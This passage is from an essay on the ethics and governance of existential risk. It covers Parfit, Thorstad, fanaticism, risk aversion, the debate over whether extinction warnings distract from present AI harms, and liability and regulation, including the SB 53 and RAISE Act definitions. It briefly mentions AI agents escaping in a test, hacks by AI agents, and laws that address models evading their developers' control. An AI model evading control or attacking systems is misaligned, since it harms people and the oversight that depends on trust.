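Many people would reply to Parfit that extinction harms only those it kills, because people who never exist cannot be worse off. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. On a strict version, total war is worse than the 99 per cent war mainly because it kills another 80 million people. The public seems torn on whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans this, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint.

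Parfit's best-known argument against such views concerns people who will exist. Suppose that a government exhausts its country's farmland and leaves people poor two centuries later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the population consists of people who would never have been born under a more careful policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, yet few people would conclude that the government did nothing wrong.

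A defender can revise the view to say that we owe a decent life to whoever comes to exist, but do not owe anybody existence. That deals with the farmland, but extinction then starts to look desirable. If misery in a future counts against it and happiness doesn't count in its favour, any future that contains some miserable people is worse than no future. Most defenders want to avoid this conclusion, but philosophers have not agreed on how.

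Extinction might also be terrible for reasons unrelated to benefits to the unborn. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do now, such as cancer research, would lose its point if nobody came after them. Greaves cites work of this kind to show that someone can consider extinction enormously bad without judging a future by its total welfare. But these arguments do not support Bostrom's arithmetic, in which the loss grows with the number of future lives. Greaves also notes that some people doubt early extinction would be bad at all, because they give priority to preventing suffering or because of what humans do to other animals.

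### Whether a high risk makes prevention more valuable

Bostrom's 10^16 lives will exist only if humanity survives for a very long time. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts that future lives count fully but argues that the high risks longtermists warn about weaken their own case.

In his simplest model, every century of human life is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + ..., which equals *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, close to Ord's overall estimate of one in six for this century, the future is worth 0.8*v*/0.2, or 4*v*. At 1 per cent it is worth 99*v*.

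Suppose that somebody removes all of this century's risk but cannot affect later risks. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, after which it faces the same prospects as it does today. The expected value rises by *v* in both cases, from 4*v* to 5*v* if the risk is 20 per cent and from 99*v* to 100*v* if it is 1 per cent.

Halving a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth no more than halving a 2 per cent risk. Each percentage point of risk removed is worth less in a more dangerous world. Removing one point this century gains 0.5*v* if the risk is 2 per cent a century but only 0.05*v* if it is 20 per cent, because at the higher risk a civilisation that survives this century will probably not last much longer.

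This greatly reduces the value in Bostrom's example. If a century of human life amounts to 10 billion lives and each century carries a 20 per cent risk, lowering this century's risk by 1 in 100 million saves the equivalent of 500 lives instead of 100 million.

Longtermists can reply that later centuries will be worth more than this one, because more people will live better lives. Thorstad tests this by assuming that a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Lowering this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is then worth 4.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*, a large increase but still far too small to restore Bostrom's figures.

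A better reply is that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described the present as a dangerous period that a civilisation passes through between acquiring powerful technology and learning to control it. If humanity reaches safety soon, preventing extinction now gives it a very long future. The table shows the value of lowering this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, for different lengths of the dangerous period and levels of risk afterwards.

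| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so quickly. Sagan hoped that people would become wiser, but neither he nor Ord explains why wisdom should grow fast enough. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, and a hostile AI or a plague could probably reach Mars too. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the risks people fear come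 from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could push one towards it.

These doubts are reasonable, but a longtermist does not need to be sure the risk will fall. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it drops to 0.01 per cent after two centuries, the reduction in the table is still worth at least 16*v*, and *v* is not small, since it is the value of everything that billions of people will experience in a hundred years. Thorstad allows that some measures may be worthwhile for people alive today. His argument is much stronger against the claim that existential risk outweighs nearly everything else than against spending more on reducing it.

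### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Taking a one-in-ten chance of a safe future seriously is sensible, but the same calculation can give great weight to a one-in-a-trillion chance. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) discusses a choice called Dyson's Wager. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that would certainly prevent a death from malaria, or to one that studies an exotic form of matter that might one day support an enormous number of happy minds.

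Suppose the donation has a 1 in 10^20 chance of making this possible, and that success would create 10^30 happy lives. The expected gain is 10^10 lives, so a donor who maximises expected value must let the malaria patient die. If the chance is only 1 in 10^40, the expected gain is the same if success would create 10^50 lives. This is fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweighs any certain modest good.

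The conclusion is hard to avoid, though most people find it absurd. Giving up the certainty of saving one life for a 99 per cent chance of saving ten seems an improvement. So does multiplying the number of lives by ten again while reducing the chance by 1 per cent of its current value. After 1,375 such exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million.

Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas use sequences like this to show that every theory has an unattractive implication. On a "reckless" theory, every exchange is worth making, which leads to fanaticism. On a "timid" theory, one of the exchanges is not worth making, however large the prize, because it slightly lowers the probability of winning. The remaining option is to accept each exchange but deny that the last gamble is better than the sure thing. This means abandoning transitivity, the principle that if A is better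 than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson prefers fanaticism to these alternatives. One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, so that each additional happy life adds less when there are already many. But then the value of a life depends on how many others there have been, and a donor choosing between charities today might need to know how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. People who reject fanaticism must also either judge choices with the same structure inconsistently or give absurd weight to tiny differences in probability.

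The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the simpler response of ignoring probabilities below some threshold, and sets his own at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Either threshold would let the donor ignore the exotic matter and prevent the death from malaria. But a high threshold can lead a group to act badly. If each of a million donors can lower the risk of a catastrophe by one in a billion, each of them would ignore that reduction under Buffon's threshold, although together they would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Monton's threshold avoids this problem, but it is too low to rule out Bostrom's example, where the probability of 1 in 100 million is 20 million times as large.

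The fanaticism objection matters less to the disputes over AI and pandemics than its prominence in the philosophical literature suggests. Even the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38 per cent, which is too high for any of these thresholds to exclude. The objection is much stronger against someone who can change the risk only minutely and needs to count 10^16 future lives to make that change look important.

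### Aversion to risk

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that dislike of risk, often treated as an obvious reason to guard against extinction, can instead be a reason to hasten it. Many people would rather have 30 good years for certain than an even chance of 100 or none, although the gamble has a higher expected value. Pettigrew thinks that this can be rational and that moral choices may reflect the same caution.

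He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good ones less. The weight of an outcome is *R*(the chance of doing at least that well) minus *R*(the chance of doing better). For a moderately cautious person, *R*(*x*) might be *x*^1.5. An even chance of 100 good years or none is then worth the same as about 35 good years for certain (0.5^1.5 × 100).

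In Pettigrew's model, a billion years of great happiness has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and a billion years of equally intense misery, perhaps under a cruel oligarchy, has a 1 in 10 million chance. Extinction within a century has a 1 per cent chance, and most of the remaining probability goes to mediocre futures. Preventing extinction raises the probability of every future in which humanity survives by the same proportion. Because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, prevention has a high expected value.

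With *R*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, the weight of the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, and the weight of the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million. Preventing extinction then adds more weight to the misery than to the happiness, so a cautious altruist should prefer to hasten a painless extinction. Pettigrew also argues that even people who like risk should be cautious when their choices could harm others. If eight climbers are roped together and three would rather turn back than risk serious injury, he thinks the leader should turn back.

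Pettigrew expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject one of the longtermist's premises. He stays neutral on whether they should, and he does not urge anyone to act on it. The result also depends on numbers that nobody can know. Pettigrew gives the long miserable future a chance of 1 in 10 million. If that chance were below about 1 in 24 million and his other figures stayed the same, the cautious altruist should prevent extinction. Spending part of the money on making good futures more likely can also restore the usual conclusion, though a more cautious person would require a larger improvement.

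Even so, the argument shows that caution supports preventing extinction above all else only if extinction is the worst outcome, a condition people often overlook. Anyone who thinks a permanent tyranny would be worse should give at least as much attention to preventing one.

### If only people now alive count

Suppose somebody rejects the moral argument entirely and counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Bostrom's risk reduction of 1 in 100 million is then worth at most 80 lives instead of 100 million. That could still justify the cost, and Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for prevention still applies because it doesn't rely on future generations. The practical argument also holds, since people alive today would be the ones without a second chance. But disasters more than a lifetime away would count for almost nothing.

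Extinction also has no special status for somebody who counts only the living. They should consider a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills half of humanity (40 million expected deaths) five times as serious as a 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills everyone (8 million). A longtermist would usually consider the pandemic far more serious, unless civilisation might never recover from the war.

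Fanaticism stops being a serious problem, because the stakes can't exceed 8 billion lives. A 1 in 10 trillion chance of killing everyone amounts to less than a thousandth of an expected death. Thorstad's and Pettigrew's objections also lose most of their importance, since they concern the value of distant centuries.

The clearest example of a loss without recovery is the sterilisation case that Schubert and colleagues tested. A catastrophe that left everyone infertile but killed nobody would hurt people who wanted children, make much of what others were working on seem pointless, and leave the last generation to grow old with nobody to look after them. Anyone who thinks it would be far worse than these harms add up to must be counting something besides harm to people now alive.

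## Whether fear of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm

A person can agree that extinction would be terrible and still object to how much people talk about it. Many critics of the AI industry think that warnings about extinction divert attention, money and legislation away from people whom AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by biased software, victims of fraud and the badly paid workers who label training data. Others complain that everyday problems leave governments too little time to prepare for rare disasters. Both are claims about cause and effect, and both sides tend to make them with more confidence than the evidence supports.

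### What the critics claim

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) in response to the Center for AI Safety's statement, and published it the same day. They accepted that AI might one day threaten humanity, but thought other AI risks were as important and much more urgent, because existing systems were already doing harm that people could reduce immediately. They also expected that a malicious person using AI could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner.

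The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. *Big bang, low bar* disputes their editorial. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Axios that existential risk was taking all the attention from matters such as jobs and schools, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

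*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out the argument that talent, funding and attention are finite, so resources spent on unlikely disasters are not available for harms that fall mainly on marginalised communities. This argument is incomplete because attention to extinction could come at the expense of sport or tax policy instead of AI bias, or it could make people more interested in everything about AI.

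A harsher version of the charge is that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts them with tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by asking for more research into present harm. He argues that AI executives point to future harm instead. Some of them called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement's language and praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

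Kayser-Bril describes a sequence of events but does not show that one caused the next. Ordinary lobbying about costs and foreign competition would have pushed in the same direction. The industry was also divided. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, complained in November 2023 that speculative predictions could draw attention away from more immediate challenges. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on a secret plan, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

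Lazar and his co-authors had a narrower, more defensible worry. They pointed out that the executives who signed the statement were well placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and that the regulations these executives proposed would strengthen their position. That could be true even if every signatory was sincere.

Some critics think the warnings are sincere but mistaken. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent unless things changed. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, takes this as good evidence that people at the companies believe what they say. But he thinks a decade of such warnings has mainly made the companies richer, because investors respond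 to each one by investing billions more. He offers no evidence that the warnings attracted the investment, and the companies' fast-growing sales are a simpler explanation.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, also call the warnings sincere but wrong, and counterproductive for safety. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build a superintelligent system. The underlying dispute is about the size of the risk. Focusing on a risk is a distraction only if it draws attention from something more important, so people who disagree about the chance of extinction will disagree about what counts as a distraction, even if they agree on where the attention went.

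### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Experiments can show whether warnings about extinction make people worry less about present harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

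Participants in three groups each saw five headlines, each with a short introduction to the story. One group saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone.

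Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome (capability), how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If extinction headlines distract people from immediate risks, the ratings for those risks should fall. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The adjusted *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses the experiments tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

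| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
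| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks, at least on the five-point scale. Of the seven results for immediate risks, six were increases, most of them small enough to be due to chance, and one was a decrease.

The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not find this decrease. Its results are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. But it recruited only Americans, so it cannot rule out an effect among Britons, who made up half of the second experiment's participants.

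Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact, which is odd because an existential harm could mean the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may be too short to express such a difference.

Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate should not be "either-or". That is fair for individual opinion, but participants saw only five headlines, far less than months of coverage, and could rate every risk highly because nothing forced them to choose. Editors have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so they do have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding,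 expertise and regulators' attention.

### Newspapers, legislatures and budgets

Extinction has not dominated news coverage of AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to extract the negative effects of AI described in English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead only of environmental ones. The sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, and a ranking over almost three years could hide a short period in which extinction dominated.

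A comparison of American outlets also gives little sign that fear of catastrophe displaces coverage of present harm. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that could annihilate humanity, yet 20.8 per cent of their articles covered misinformation, almost the same share as in left-leaning outlets (21.6 per cent).

Both counts end before September 2026, when the balance may have changed. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the coverage of Coxon's resignation with that of the summer's hacks by AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The hacks had actually happened, but by their account received a smattering of headlines and orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon's prediction. They think this is because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary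 people, whereas extinction is frightening. AI safety researchers were also eager to talk to reporters once there was an event to discuss.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no count of articles, and CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* described the Hugging Face break-in as dominating the news. The CBS report came out after Coxon resigned, so both accounts could be right if his warning led reporters to cover the break-in again. In that case, fear of extinction would have drawn attention to a documented failure.

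American state committees on AI have paid more attention to its benefits than to dangers of any kind. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed reports from all 18 states whose committees had published one, and found that the reports tended to discuss risks briefly and vaguely. If these reports neglected bias and fraud, the committees' interest in AI's benefits is a more likely reason than fear of AI.

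Governments have given catastrophic risk some attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points to Britain's 2023 international summit and to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed largely at existential risk. But the governor vetoed SB 1047 in the same month he signed several bills against deepfakes. President Biden's order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, also covered bias, fraud and privacy.

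When Hoes and Gilardi's results appeared, Narayanan, one of the critics of 2023, wrote that he had been wrong about distraction, and that campaigners on the two sides had often helped each other despite their reluctance to cooperate. After Coxon's resignation, proposals in the United States ranged from a ban on superintelligence to a compulsory "kill switch", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. These proposals fit Mollick's complaint better, but nobody has yet shown that bills on jobs or bias lost time because of them.

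In the reported figures, more funding goes to existential risk than to present harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that one organisation, the Future of Life Institute, received more than 600 million dollars for work on existential risk from AI. In November 2023, ten American foundations together promised more than 200 million for work on AI's present harms. But a large gift to one cause does not necessarily take money from another, since the donor might never have paid for research on bias. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, 570,000 dollars over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group 1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year, though one grant is weak evidence about the whole field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists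 the influence of funders as a question for future research.

### Whether everyday harms crowd out preparation

The public may pay too little attention to AI for fear of catastrophe to draw much of it away from present harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which about half a per cent of people name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue. Many more say they are concerned when asked about AI directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives.

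Governments easily neglect rare disasters such as pandemics, even when the evidence of the risk is good. In 2019, months before COVID-19 appeared, a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries 1 to 2 dollars per person a year.

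For 8 billion people, that is 8 to 16 billion dollars a year. By the estimate cited earlier, COVID-19 cost the United States alone 16 trillion dollars, enough to cover the higher figure for a thousand years.

Governments still did not adequately fund pandemic preparedness. Narayanan and Kapoor count at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and most of the recommendations were not carried out. Funding fell short even after COVID-19. The World Bank and the WHO estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more in foreign help every year, but the Pandemic Fund, which donors created that year, began with pledges of roughly $2 billion in total.

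This is strong evidence of neglect, but weaker evidence that everyday harms caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward politicians for relief but not for preparation. If they are right, a government could ignore the next pandemic even if it had no other problems.

Cybersecurity is a closer fit, because the field did organise itself around frequent harm and leave rare harm largely unexamined. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, companies have kept the expected losses from everyday attacks manageable, but the profession has no tradition of modelling an attack that brings down much of the internet. The insurance market Lloyd's does not cover severe state-backed attacks, because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. Slow damage is also neglected. Chatbots send fewer readers to news sites than search engines did, and people get used to the decline of journalism because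 no single day brings a crisis.

### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures are worth having whether the concern is present harm or catastrophe. Incident reporting is the clearest case, since one system can record both a benefits program that wrongly accuses claimants and a test in which AI agents escape. Allaham and colleagues note that databases of AI incidents draw on news reports, so a harm that journalists miss may go unrecorded. A duty to report incidents would make the record depend less on what frightens readers.

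Research on present harm and research on catastrophe can also overlap. *Mind the Gap!* observes that AI ethics researchers want transparency and AI safety researchers want interpretability, and that both are trying to find out why a system behaves as it does. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. Misinformation, for example, could weaken the response to a pandemic, so reducing it might help both in ordinary times and during a catastrophe.

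Other measures compete directly for money or staff. A stockpile of protective equipment for a severe pandemic does nothing for patients in a year without a pandemic, and the same money could pay for nurses. A grant for research on controlling future AI systems cannot also pay for an audit of hiring software. Even a shared reporting office would have to decide whether to investigate a hundred complaints of discrimination first or one near-miss in a laboratory.

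## Which rules suit which danger

Governments can let victims sue after a dangerous activity has harmed them, or set rules that apply before any harm occurs. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which approach works better. The table applies them to a driver using a phone and to a company whose technology could cause a catastrophe.

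| Factor | Driver on a phone | Company that could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk better | The driver | Usually the company, but perhaps nobody |
| Whether the culprit could pay | At least partly, through compulsory insurance | No |
| Whether victims would sue | Often | Perhaps not, if they are dead or cannot trace the cause |
| Cost of running the system | Lawsuits cost money only after a crash | Inspections cost money every year, even if no disaster comes |

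### Why liability fails for catastrophe

Suppose a firm spends *x* on safety, the chance of an accident is then *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm worth *h*. Society does best when the total, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, is as small as possible. As Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents*, a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes faces the same total, so it will choose the best level of safety in its own interest. No official has to work out which precautions are worthwhile, but this works only if the firm can pay for the harm.

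Suppose a firm worth 10 billion dollars runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing a loss of 1 trillion dollars. The expected harm is 1 trillion / 1,000, or 1 billion dollars a year. A court can't take more than the firm has, so the firm's expected liability is at most 10 billion / 1,000, or 10 million dollars a year. Removing the risk would be worth up to 1 billion dollars a year to society, but no more than 10 million to the firm.

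Suppose that each 4 million dollars of safety spending halves the remaining risk. The first halving saves the firm 5 million dollars in expected liability, so the firm pays for it. The second would save only 2.5 million, so the firm stops, with the risk at 1 in 2,000. For society, even the seventh halving is worth 7.8 million dollars. Seven halvings would bring the risk down to 1 in 128,000, so the firm saves 24 million dollars by leaving the risk 64 times too high.

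Another firm of the same size might cause 1,000 separate injuries a year, each costing 1 million dollars. The expected harm is again 1 billion dollars, but this firm can pay, at least for several years, so it has good reason to prevent the injuries.

Economists call a firm that cannot pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof". Raising the damages does not help, because the firm already cannot pay them. Shavell's remedies include requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets and making whoever controls the firm pay as well. These measures can help with a loss of 20 billion dollars, but hardly any company could cover a trillion.

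Harm that builds up slowly can also exceed a firm's assets. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and set up a trust for people its products had made ill. By 2019 the trust was paying successful claimants 5.1 per cent of what their claims were worth.

Liability is not ideal for routine harm either. Most people whose location a phone carrier sold never found out, so they could not sue. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the system spends at least another dollar. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape paying.

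### What insurers will not cover

Insurance could in principle solve the problem, since an insurer can pay a claim that would ruin the firm and would charge more to firms that took risks. But insurers depend on losses being independent of one another.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a 1-million-dollar claim, so it expects to pay 100 million dollars a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is only about 10 million, and a modest reserve is enough. If a single event would trigger every claim, the expected payout is the same, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing 10 billion and would have to keep nearly that much available. If investors wanted an 8 per cent return on that money, holding it would cost about 800 million dollars a year, eight times the expected claims.

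Few customers would pay such a premium, so insurers usually exclude these losses. Ordinary home insurance does not cover war or nuclear accidents, and Lloyd's excludes severe state-backed cyberattacks. AI as Normal Technology argues that markets are bad at pricing very rare losses. Since 1957, a law has limited the liability of American nuclear power stations. The operators' insurance and a shared pool cover about 16 billion dollars, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

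The same problem can delay measures that protect people. In April 1976 Congress approved 135 million dollars to vaccinate Americans against swine flu, but the manufacturers could not get full liability insurance, as Epstein recounts in *Products Liability*. They feared lawsuits from people claiming they had not been warned about side effects. Tens of millions of people were to receive the same vaccine, so one unknown side effect could have led to a huge number of claims at once. The federal government took over the liability that August. It stopped the programme in December after reports of a rare form of paralysis, and the expected pandemic never came.

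### Rules about conduct

More than half of American states forbid drivers to hold a phone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied three states that tightened their laws in 2017, using Colorado and Idaho for comparison. Rear-end crashes that caused injuries fell by about 9 per cent in Oregon and 11 per cent in Washington, but did not fall in California. The institute suggested that California's less clear wording and lower fines might be the reason. The study covered only three states that changed their laws, so other differences between them could explain the results.

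The effect of a ban may also fade. In a 2013 study of texting bans, the economists Rahi Abouk and Scott Adams looked at fatal crashes involving a single vehicle with a single occupant. Where police could stop drivers just for texting, these crashes fell at first but returned almost to their earlier level within a few months.

A ban can be useful even if many people ignore it. If half of the drivers who text stop, deaths from texting should fall by roughly half. Partial compliance is not good enough when one violation could cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a thousand actors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a disaster. If a ban deterred nine out of ten of them, the remaining hundred would together still have a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year, and a 63 per cent chance over a century. In practice the risk would fall by less, because the people most likely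 to ignore the ban are those who want to do harm.

### Treaties on nuclear and biological weapons

For this reason governments try to keep the most destructive technologies out of most people's hands altogether. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

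In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fully explain this, since many countries relied on American protection or found the weapons too expensive. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991. Still, inspectors have something definite to look for, because nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium.

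The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons for every member but has no inspection system. Vaccine research uses many of the same microbes and machines as weapons research, so whether work is legal depends largely on its purpose. The Soviet Union helped launch the convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. Members have discussed verification again in recent years but have not agreed on a system.

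In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for governments to control it in the same way. Training an advanced model takes specialised chips that few countries can make, which gives governments some control at that stage. But a model that helps chemists find medicines could also help someone make a nerve agent, and once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it. Klyman and Piliero recommend agreements about behaviour, which do not go out of date whenever the technology changes. An example is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed how their warships would act near one another.

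They make nuclear technology sound easier to divide into civilian and military uses than it is. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and France reprocesses used fuel to generate electricity. Agreements about behaviour also depend on the parties fearing retaliation, which may restrain China and the United States but would not restrain a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

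### Where AI laws draw the line

American states have begun to regulate the most capable AI models because of the harm they could do. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to "more than one billion dollars" in property damage or loss. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, adds that the harm must come from a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

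- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, with "more than fifty people" and "more than one billion dollars". The threshold of fifty people is far below any death toll researchers use to define a global catastrophe. At the 2024 rate, recorded phone-related crashes kill 50 Americans about every six weeks, though not in a single incident.

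New York's law was originally stricter. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and banned developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. Hochul complained that its obligations were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The changes removed the ban on deployment and cut the fines by nine-tenths.

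The remaining rules in both states mainly require disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, summarise their risk assessments and report serious incidents. The laws do not set a maximum level of risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, whose safety promises were previously voluntary.

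The European Union's AI Act covers both routine harm and catastrophe. It prohibits some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. It allows high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, if they meet requirements for testing, records and human oversight. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models whose risks could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their developers must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents. The table compares these rules with the two state laws.

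| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | No fixed number |
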